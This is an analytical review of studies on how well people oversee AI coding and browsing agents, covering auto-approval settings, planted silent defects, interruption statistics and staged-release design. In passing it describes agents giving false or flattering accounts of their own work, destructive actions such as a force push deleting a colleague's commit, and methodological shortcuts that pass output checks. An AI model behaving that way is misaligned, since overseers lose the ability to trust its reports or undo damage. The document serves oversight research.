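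A test of oversight should therefore record whether the person obtained evidence that could reveal the fault. Evidence qualifies if it would have looked different had the agent done the work properly. This measure splits success into three steps:

share fixed = share who obtain revealing evidence × share of those who recognise the fault × share of those who repair it.

In this study, that is 35/71 × 30/35 × 26/30, or about 37%. Adding the two defects that people fixed another way brings the total to 39%.

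Failures at different steps need different remedies. Someone who never tests a refund needs help choosing tests, while someone who sees a $40 total and doesn't realise it should be zero needs a clearer statement of the requirement. The steps also help explain why more silent defects were fixed in the second round of the study (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36).

| | First round | Second round |
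|---|---|---|
| Obtained revealing evidence | 15 of 36 (42%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Recognised the defect, given that evidence | 11 of 15 (73%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Repaired it, once recognised | 9 of 11 (82%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |

People were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they chose more revealing ones and were better at recognizing what they showed. The statistical evidence is stronger for the improvement in recognition than for the improvement in the choice of checks. Some of the improvement probably came from suspicion. After seeing the first-round results, one participant suspected a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly. This is another reason to delay feedback when a trial is meant to measure ordinary vigilance.

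Visible failures may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If further studies confirm it, testers should put some ordinary work between planted faults.

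To use this measure, testers have to decide in advance what evidence would reveal each planted fault. For the force push, it could be the branch's history on the server or the command in the agent's log. A passing test suite would not count, since the tests pass whether or not the colleague's commit is gone. Reading code, unlike running a test, leaves no record, so testers may need a screen recording or a short interview afterwards to find out what the person saw.

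Software could also show the user the evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested programs that pick out an agent's consequential decisions and the evidence for them. Their main experiments measured the programs' accuracy, not whether people caught more faults.

### Clearer displays and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a better display of an agent's steps helps people find its errors. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web, lists its planned steps and actions, and keeps screenshots of the pages it visits.

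In one task from the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because she happened to be watching at the time.

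The savings could be wrong even when the arithmetic was correct. To catch the error, participants had to find a price or an assumption in a long list of steps, much of which they found repetitive, and some chose not to look. One participant noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted it anyway.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A checklist set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. People often accepted a wrong answer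 because the agent's approach looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the approach but hides mistakes in individual steps.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record of the agent's steps and compared this version with the ordinary display. Each person judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each version.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
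| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new display did not help people catch any more errors. Its small advantage in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just larger than chance would readily explain.

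The new display may have raised confidence because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own record. Any error in that record could therefore produce a wrong tick. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the record, and an automatic version that relied on it would have the same weakness. A developer who returns to a finished session in auto mode faces a similar risk if she reads only the agent's summary. A company testing such a summary should include cases where the agent's account of its own work is false.

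Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, though several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. They may therefore have caught more errors than they would in ordinary use, and the extra searching may have hidden a difference between the displays. With 12 people, the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

### Following the agent's path on manipulative websites

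In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, the 22 participants supervised an agent during its tasks, though they were watching recordings. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions. The researchers compared how often people avoided 16 kinds of manipulative design when supervising the agent and when doing the tasks themselves.

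Averaged over the 16 designs, avoidance rose from 72% when people worked alone to 85% when they oversaw the agent. The paper's text reports improvements in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates it gives improve for only ten, stay the same for four and fall for two. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for harmful default settings but fell from 40% to 25% for forced registration. Each rate for a single design comes from only about 11 people, so the individual changes are very uncertain.

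It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from human oversight. The researchers chose Operator because it had avoided more manipulation than the other agents they had tested. A participant who never intervened would have done as well as Operator did in the recording. Isolating the person's contribution would require comparing the same recordings with and without a supervisor.

When people did intervene, they often skipped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Skipping the task could protect them from a manipulative design they had not noticed. Participants said they had not noticed a manipulative design in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. They lost nothing by skipping a task in the study, so they may have been more cautious than people who need the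 task done.

Participants tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One accepted its choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided the bags might be too small. Others inspected only the tab the agent had opened and so missed the alternatives. This resembles the loss of situation awareness found in earlier automation research, but here people were actively watching. The agent's path determined what they saw, so they had little chance of noticing a better product or a warning elsewhere on the site.

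The display showed the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. People almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This suggests that a few well-chosen prompts can get people's attention, although a one-hour session with eight recordings can't show whether they would still read the prompts after months of use.

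### What fieldwork adds to a test

In these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as an error, but at work that can depend on who will use the result and for what. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory in which biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies.

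The agent's final figures fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output. The team discovered only by retracing the agent's steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a false result with another set of flies.

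A reviewer could not have found this fault from the output alone, because the numbers were acceptable. The reviewer needed to see how the agent had calculated them and to know how the laboratory expects such work to be done. Someone who wanted only a rough estimate might not have minded. So in a situated test, the people who rely on the work have to help define what counts as a fault, including faults that leave the final answer acceptable.

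Experts may also know quick ways to find mistakes. For another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds and can reveal a whole class of mistakes. But it can't reveal that each label has been attached to the neighbouring video frame, which can happen when the agent moves data between two programming languages that number frames differently.

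Review standards also vary within software development. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed approved every line personally, because coworkers relied on the developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. A test that applied the same review standard to both would be too strict for the second developer or too lax for the first.

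Time pressure explains many of the shortcuts that the developers took. One said that watching and criticising every step does not scale for someone who has to move fast. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour. Unlike participants in a laboratory, developers have other things to do with that time.

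Dhanorkar and colleagues found four common shortcuts in reviewing finished work:

- treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming the code and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent in areas the developer does not know

The billing task shows how the second shortcut can fail, and the aquarium question shows the danger of the third. But a shortcut can be reasonable when a mistake would be easy to fix, and the interviews don't measure how many defects each one lets through.

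The last shortcut is hard to recognise from the outside. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Measured by activity, this review was about as thorough as review gets, but the developer may not have known enough Go to catch a mistake particular to the language. The developer said the feature worked, so the episode is not evidence that the review failed. Even so, it illustrates why a test should record what reviewers know as well as what they read.

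People who notice a fault need the authority to act on it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or require it to run again, and that they set aside time for this work. They do not estimate how often people lack the authority they need. Every participant in a laboratory can stop the agent without asking anybody, but an engineer at work may share the agent with other teams or need a manager's consent to miss a deadline. A situated test should keep such restrictions, or it may count people as able to intervene who would hesitate to do so in their jobs.

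Passi worked on both fieldwork studies, so each supports the other less than an independent study would. The biologists were also only partly like ordinary users. They were evaluating agents, ran them on prepared tasks and examined the records afterwards, so their experience is more relevant to reviewing finished work than to supervising an agent during a working day.

### The missing comparison between autonomy settings

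None of these studies changed the autonomy setting while keeping the people and tasks the same. Dissanayake and colleagues let the agent edit files freely in every task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied how they displayed finished work, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* compared supervising an agent with doing the task oneself. The interviews with developers took place months before auto mode existed.

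So we can't tell from these studies how removing permission prompts affects review. The developer may have more attention left for the final check, or she may check less well because she has seen less of the agent's work. People working without prompts missed 61% of silent defects, but we can't infer from this how many they would have missed with prompts.

That 61% also depends heavily on the choice of defects. People would have missed about a quarter of them if all six had resembled the billing error, and more than nine in ten if all six had resembled the error in the class times. Like Anthropic's testers, the participants had no stake in the code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

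An experiment could randomly assign developers to manual or auto mode, plant the same silent defects in both groups, and record who gets evidence that reveals a defect and who fixes it. With one defect per person, it would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fix rates of 40% and 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. None of the laboratory studies had more than 36 participants. Smaller studies are still useful for learning how reviews go wrong and choosing which defects to plant.

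Even a large experiment of this kind would provide little evidence of how often people step in when nobody has asked them to supervise. Measuring that requires records of ordinary sessions, in which users can interrupt the agent, ignore it or leave the room.

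## Usage records from deployed agents

Each session with a deployed agent produces a log of what the agent did, how the user answered each permission prompt and when the user intervened. The developer can count these events across millions of sessions without recruiting participants. But users choose their own settings and tasks, so a difference between two groups of sessions may come from the users or their tasks rather than the setting. Many of the published figures also mean something different when calculated with another denominator, such as turns instead of sessions.

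### Changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, collected in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude, covered many more kinds of work, but only as individual tool calls that Anthropic could not link into sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude, rather than a person, classified the records.

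People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Auto mode did not come out until March, so these users had given up approval prompts without an automated approver to replace them.

Interruptions also became more common. Anthropic counted them per turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%, a relative increase of about 80%. The technology site The Decoder reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is fair if the change is measured in percentage points.

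Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, so more auto-approval does not mean less oversight. In its view, newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

### Other reasons to interrupt more often

Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Harder tasks also tend to take longer, which leaves more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per minute were constant, turns about 84% longer would be enough to raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's post does not give turn length by user experience.

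Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, offers some evidence that tasks became harder. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, so people were taking on more ambitious work while they gained experience. A model also rated each user's expertise in the subject of the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically led to five agent actions and an expert's to 12, or 2.4 times as many. After adjustment for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model used, each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 41% over four steps. Much of the raw difference therefore reflects what experts work on, when they do it and which model they use. Expertise in a subject is not the same as experience with Claude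 Code, but the February comparison could easily contain a similar effect.

A less reassuring possibility is that users interrupt more because they have lost an earlier chance to object. In manual mode, a developer can refuse a force push before it runs. With auto-approval, she can only interrupt it, and the command may finish within seconds. Suppose she used to refuse seven actions and interrupt five, and now refuses three and interrupts nine. She still objects twelve times, but four more of those objections come after the action has started.

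Could the change of setting account for the whole increase? Suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether a session has auto-approval, and turns divide between the settings as sessions do. Then

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5% and 0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%,

where *a* is the rate with auto-approval and *m* the rate without it. The solution is 21% for *a* and 1% for *m*. That is a large gap, so the change of setting is probably not the whole explanation, but Anthropic could settle the point by publishing the two rates.

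The experienced users are also an unusual group. The study's figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Someone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. The newcomers include everyone who tried the product and stopped using it. Some of the heavy users may have auto-approved from their first week, in which case light users dropping out of the comparison would explain part of the apparent shift.

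Users' reasons for interrupting agents are consistent with better supervision, though not specifically with supervision for safety. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The listed reasons do not include preventing damage, although some corrections may have prevented it.

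An analyst could separate these explanations by following the same people over time, comparing tasks of similar difficulty and recording whether the harmful action had already run when the user interrupted. Anthropic's figures count an interruption made after a password has been sent the same as one that prevents the leak.

### The agent's questions and its longest runs

The agent can also return a decision to the user by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and according to Anthropic it asked more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the count.

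*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 repositories, logged in public with the agreement of the open-source developers involved. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent had written. The claim that the agent stops itself more often than people stop it therefore does not hold everywhere, although these developers are early adopters who work in public, and their sessions are mostly later than Anthropic's.

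Interruptions were a small part of how these developers steered the agent. After roughly 46% of prompts, they pushed back when the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. An analysis that counted only interruptions would miss most of their objections, but these later objections come too late to prevent irreversible actions.

The interruption rate in SWE-chat stayed stable over the observation period, which began before auto mode launched and ended after the default changed. This is weak evidence about auto mode, because Baumann and colleagues do not separate sessions by permission setting.

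Most turns are short. The median was about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in SWE-chat. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The 99.9th percentile in SWE-chat was 55 minutes.

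Anthropic points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Records from its own staff also suggest this. From August to December, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures measure how well the agent gets work done. An agent that finishes more tasks with less help doesn't necessarily attempt fewer harmful actions, and interventions may have fallen because people had less to correct or because they had stopped checking.

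### Approval rates and what the settings hide

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. If the company calculated both figures in the same way, refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or the people who refused most may have moved to auto mode.

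Since a high approval rate alone does not prove inattention, Anthropic compares it with the 39% of plans that users reject. The difference suggests inattention, but a plan contains many steps, and a user who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan. A user who objected to 3% of steps, independently, whether they were shown one at a time or in a plan, would reject about 39% of 16-step plans. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. A better sign of inattention would be how long each prompt stayed on the screen, since half a second is too short to read a ten-line command.

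The approval rate also leaves out every command that never produced a prompt. Anthropic's figures for June show how many people had loosened manual mode:

| What users had done | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, at least once | 62% | Users |
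| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

Anthropic says that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is not entirely clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had a rule that allowed almost anything, and in the second about 24% did. The 62% includes people who used bypass mode once and went back, so it overstates how many worked without prompts on a given day. The 25% may understate the use of bypass mode, because a session that begins in manual mode can change later.

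The nominal autonomy setting is a poor baseline because it doesn't show how many actions a person reviewed. Suppose a developer in manual mode has an agent that runs 1,000 shell commands in a month, and a rule she wrote in her first week covers 700 of them. She gets prompts for the other 300 and refuses nine. Her approval rate is 97%, but she decided on only 30% of the commands. Assuming she reviewed all 1,000 would exaggerate how much human review auto mode removes, while assuming she reviewed none would leave out the nine refusals, which may have mattered. The log should record who or what allowed each action: the person, a standing rule, a program or nobody.

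### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared actual harm under the two settings. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only those from account holders who had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

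Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. The company presents this as evidence that auto mode prevents harmful actions.

But a team choosing a setting wants to know the rate of harm among all sessions, and these are rates among flagged ones. To get from one to the other, we need to know how often each kind of session is flagged:

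harmful sessions found ÷ all sessions = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm.

Anthropic has not published the share of sessions flagged. The table uses an assumed share of 1% for manual approval and three different assumed shares for auto mode. Each row covers 100,000 sessions.

| Setting | Flagged sessions | Share of these with serious harm | Harmful sessions found |
|---|---|---|---|
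| Manual approval, 1% flagged | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, 1% flagged | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |
| Auto mode, 2% flagged | 2,000 | 2.4% | 48 |
| Auto mode, 3% flagged | 3,000 | 2.4% | 72 |

The order reverses when auto mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times (6.3 / 2.4) as often as manual ones. This break-even ratio is the same for any flagging rate under manual approval.

Such a ratio is plausible. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer, and longer sessions contain more actions that might be flagged. If the safety systems also respond to dangerous attempts, they will flag sessions in which the automated approver blocked the attempt and no harm occurred. Those sessions would lower the share of flagged sessions that involve harm, even if the number of harmful actions stayed the same. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block. However, auto mode sessions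 may be flagged less often, in which case auto mode's advantage per session would be larger than the published figures suggest.

The calculation covers only harm that the safety systems detect. If those systems rely partly on signs of trouble in the conversation, such as a user's complaint, they would detect harm more easily in manual sessions. A developer who watches each command may complain to the agent at once, while one who left the agent running may discover the damage the next day and not tell the agent about it.

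The grading could also favour auto mode. When a developer clears a block by naming the action she wants, her message makes the action look explicitly requested, so any harm that follows is not counted. In manual mode she presses "yes", which the grading model might not treat as a request. Anthropic does not explain how the model handled such cases or how often people agreed with its grades.

Users were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen it. They may have been more interested in safety than the average user, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. Either would make auto mode look better than it is. The manual group presumably included many people whose broad rules let their most dangerous commands run without a prompt. Comparing auto mode with this group is reasonable for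 a company choosing a default, because these are the people who would switch, but it reveals little about someone who reads every prompt. Accounts that share their data may also differ from those that don't, for instance if firms with sensitive code tend to opt out.

Anthropic does not give the number of sessions either. A study would need about 425 flagged sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6.3% and 2.4%, at the usual 5% significance level. The company probably has many more than that, but a larger sample would not fix the other problems.

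The comparison still deserves some weight because it covers harm in people's own projects, which the experiment with 1,053 paid testers could not measure, and because it found an effect in the same direction as that experiment. Publishing the flagging rates would make it considerably more informative, as would comparing the same users before and after they switched. Assigning the default at random would address the self-selection.

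### More pull requests

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It does not say whether it compared these users with colleagues or with their own earlier output. If it compared them with colleagues, the auto mode users may have been more productive before they started using it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked everyone to double their output with AI. Early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than other developers before they used any AI tool. The study therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used coworkers' output to estimate what would have happened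 without the tools.

| Method | Estimated increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Company average, early 2025 against April 2026 | 109% |
| Same developers before and after adoption, with one adjustment for the months after the company set its target | 42% |
| The same, with an adjustment for each calendar month | 22% |
| Comparison only with colleagues who had not yet adopted (two methods) | 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level |

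The last three rows treat the effect of adoption as a one-time increase. The gain seems to have grown with use, so these averages may understate it. He and colleagues' main estimate is a 46% increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. They are confident that adoption raised output, but less confident about how much. The same records can produce an effect well above or well below 25%, depending on the comparison, so "25% more" is hard to interpret if the comparison isn't stated. That figure also concerns a switch from one permission setting to another, which is a smaller change than adoption.

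More pull requests also mean more work for whoever checks them. At this company their number grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle:

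| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviews than before, including more reviews with comments, but about nine times as many changes as before were merged without any human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment doubled.

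Merging unreviewed code did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, but total output had grown, so at April's level of use each developer was making about 1.4 times as many of these reversals as without AI. He and colleagues caution that counts of reversals and quick fixes miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, so the data cannot rule out slower damage.

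These findings matter for auto mode because its users often leave their checking until the end. Adobe and Nuro, two of Anthropic's customers, let agents run in auto mode and have engineers review the finished pull requests. Auto mode's exemption for project edits also depends on somebody inspecting them later. He and colleagues did not record which permission settings developers used, so their study can't show that auto mode weakens later review. It does show that later review can decline when output rises, and that this decline would not have been visible in the company's measure of success, the number of merged pull requests.

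Human review may also decline for reasons that have little to do with the agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a small number of prolific people. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, human review fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so much of the difference between them and other contributors predated those agents.

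Cause and effect can also be reversed. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI reviewers because they have too many pull requests to handle. Someone who simply compares teams might find the heaviest backlogs among those that use AI for review and wrongly conclude that the tool caused them.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular repositories had no recorded review. Maintainers may have read some of these changes and merged them without comment, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked. An approval without comment is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the change carefully or not at all.

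### Should rules require approval of every action?

In February, Anthropic argued that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene when it matters.

There is strong evidence that approval prompts cause friction. Roughly half of active command-line users had written rules to avoid prompts, and most had at some point turned them off more broadly. An approval rule that users routinely evade will protect them less than its wording suggests. Step-by-step approval also becomes less practical as the work gets longer. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes mislabeled calls as having human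 involvement.

The claim about safety is modest, since "without necessarily" means only that a safety benefit isn't guaranteed. The experiment with paid testers supports it, as most of them approved the dangerous command. But the February study did not measure harm, so it can't show that people who stopped approving actions were as safe as before. Users' preferences are also inconclusive, because people may drop a precaution either because it is useless or because it takes time every day and the accident it prevents is rare or harms somebody else. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the habits of experienced programmers may be a poor guide to medicine or finance. The company also sells the agents that such a rule would slow down.

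Its objection to requiring human approval is much weaker when the rule covers only a few kinds of action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who had to approve only those would get about one prompt for every 125 actions. Some system would first have to identify the irreversible actions, and it would make mistakes. It is also uncertain whether people would read such rare prompts carefully, but the prompts would add only a small fraction of the friction that users now avoid.

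A rule based on the ability to intervene would be harder to enforce, because the interruption rate does not measure that ability. A user may never interrupt because the agent makes no mistakes, or because the user is not watching it.

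## Field trials and staged release

Usage records describe settings that people chose for themselves. In a field trial, the company decides who gets a new setting and when, so it can compare similar people and withdraw the setting if the results are bad. Zhu and Cai propose a principle for such decisions called justified delegation, which lets an agent do more only where there is evidence that failures can be detected, that recovery is safe, and that people have suitable control. They offer it as a rule of thumb and don't specify how to collect the evidence.

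Suppose a retailer receives 20,000 refund requests a month. An AI agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order and proposes a refund, and one of 40 support employees approves or refuses it. The retailer wants to let the agent issue refunds of up to $100 without an employee, subject to an automated approver. A situated test of this change would have seven steps:

1. Describe the change and what employees actually do now.
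2. List the possible harms and the human tasks that the change could weaken.
3. Make a shadow run, in which the retailer records the new approver's decisions while employees still decide.
4. Try the new setting on refunds that the retailer can cancel.
5. Choose at random which employees get it.
6. Widen it in stages, with stopping and rollback conditions fixed beforehand.
7. Repeat the relevant steps when the model, tools, users or workload change.

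### From current practice to a shadow run

The retailer's policy requires an employee to review every refund. A few days of observation might show that claims under $15 are already paid under a standing rule, and that employees open the order record for only a third of the rest. The test should compare the new setting with this partial review.

The obvious harm is paying someone who isn't owed anything. The agent could also pay twice, turn away a customer with a good claim, or reveal another customer's order. The $100 limit applies to each payment but not to the total. A fraudster who finds a message that works can send it 500 times and collect $50,000.

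Employees who read refund requests may also notice that one batch of kettles is faulty, or that ten accounts share an address. An approver that looks at one refund at a time will not notice either. Employees will still handle disputed refunds above $100, and they need practice with ordinary refunds to judge those. The retailer should choose a measure for each of these tasks, such as the number of days before someone reports a faulty batch.

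In the shadow run, employees should not see the approver's answers, which might influence their own. Suppose the run covers 10,000 requests, and the employee and the approver both approve 9,300 of them. Auditors who see neither answer then check every request that either one refused, and a random 500 of the 9,300. They find five wrong refunds among the 500, so they estimate about 93 among the 9,300.

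| Decision | Requests | Should have been refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both approved | 9,300 | 93 (estimated) |
| Only the employee refused | 120 | 70 |
| Only the approver refused | 380 | 150 |
| Both refused | 200 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 503 |

The approver missed 163 of the 503 bad requests (32%) and the employees missed 243 (48%). Both counts include an estimated 93 bad requests that the employee and the approver both approved. If the auditors had skipped the requests that both approved, they would have left out these shared mistakes, and the miss rates would have appeared to be 17% and 37%. Auditors may be tempted to skip such requests because they are numerous and dull to check. The estimate of 93 is rough because it is based on only five errors in a sample of 500, so the approver's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 46%.

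A shadow run can't show how people react, because the approver's decisions have no consequences. Customers don't discover that refunds have become instant, and employees keep reading requests as before. The retailer could next let the agent grant store credit that customers can't spend for 24 hours. If employees check the credits during that time, the retailer can measure the share of harm undone by how many wrong credits they cancel. Employees may be less careful with credit than with cash, so this stage can't show how they will behave later.

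### Randomising the default

The retailer now wants to know how automatic refunds affect the number of wrong payments. It can't force employees to use them, because some will want to review particular cases. But it can randomly assign half of the employees to automatic refunds by default and the other half to manual approval, and let everyone switch.

In this example, the employees fall into three groups, each making a different number of wrong refunds per 1,000 requests.

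| Employees | Share | Wrong refunds with manual approval | Wrong refunds with automatic refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose automatic refunds | 25% | – | 8 |
| Keep whichever default they get | 60% | 10 | 15 |
| Always choose manual approval | 15% | 20 | – |

The retailer can't tell which group an employee belongs to, but it can observe the averages. If every employee handles the same number of requests, the two defaults produce

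automatic default: 0.25 × 8 + 0.60 × 15 + 0.15 × 20 = 14 wrong refunds per 1,000

manual default: 0.25 × 8 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 11 wrong refunds per 1,000.

The automatic default therefore causes 3 extra wrong refunds per 1,000. This figure, called the intention-to-treat effect, includes the people who switched back. It is the right measure for a company choosing a default, because people will also switch back after the release.

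The retailer can go further by dividing this effect by the difference in use. With the automatic default 85% of employees use automatic refunds, and with the manual default 25% do, so

3 / (0.85 − 0.25) = 5 extra wrong refunds per 1,000.

This is the effect of automatic refunds on the employees who keep whichever default they get. It does not measure the effect on the 15% who always choose manual approval, who might do better or worse if the retailer removed the choice.

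Comparing users of the two settings would have given the opposite result to the trial. Across both halves of the trial, people using automatic refunds make 11.8 wrong refunds per 1,000, while people approving by hand make 13.3. Automatic refunds look safer only because the employees who seek them out make far fewer mistakes than those who avoid them. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions could be misleading for the same reason.

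The figure of 5 is valid only if the default has no effect except through the setting people use, which may not be true. For example, an employee who starts with automatic refunds may switch to manual approval but check less carefully than before, having taken the default as a sign that the company trusts the agent. The figure of 3 would still correctly measure the default's effect, but dividing it by 0.60 would no longer isolate the effect of automatic refunds. Both figures are also valid only if employees in one half don't affect those in the other, for example by passing them difficult cases.

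The retailer should assign defaults by employee rather than by refund, because an employee who saw both defaults in one shift would carry habits from one to the other. The trial should also last long enough for those habits to form.

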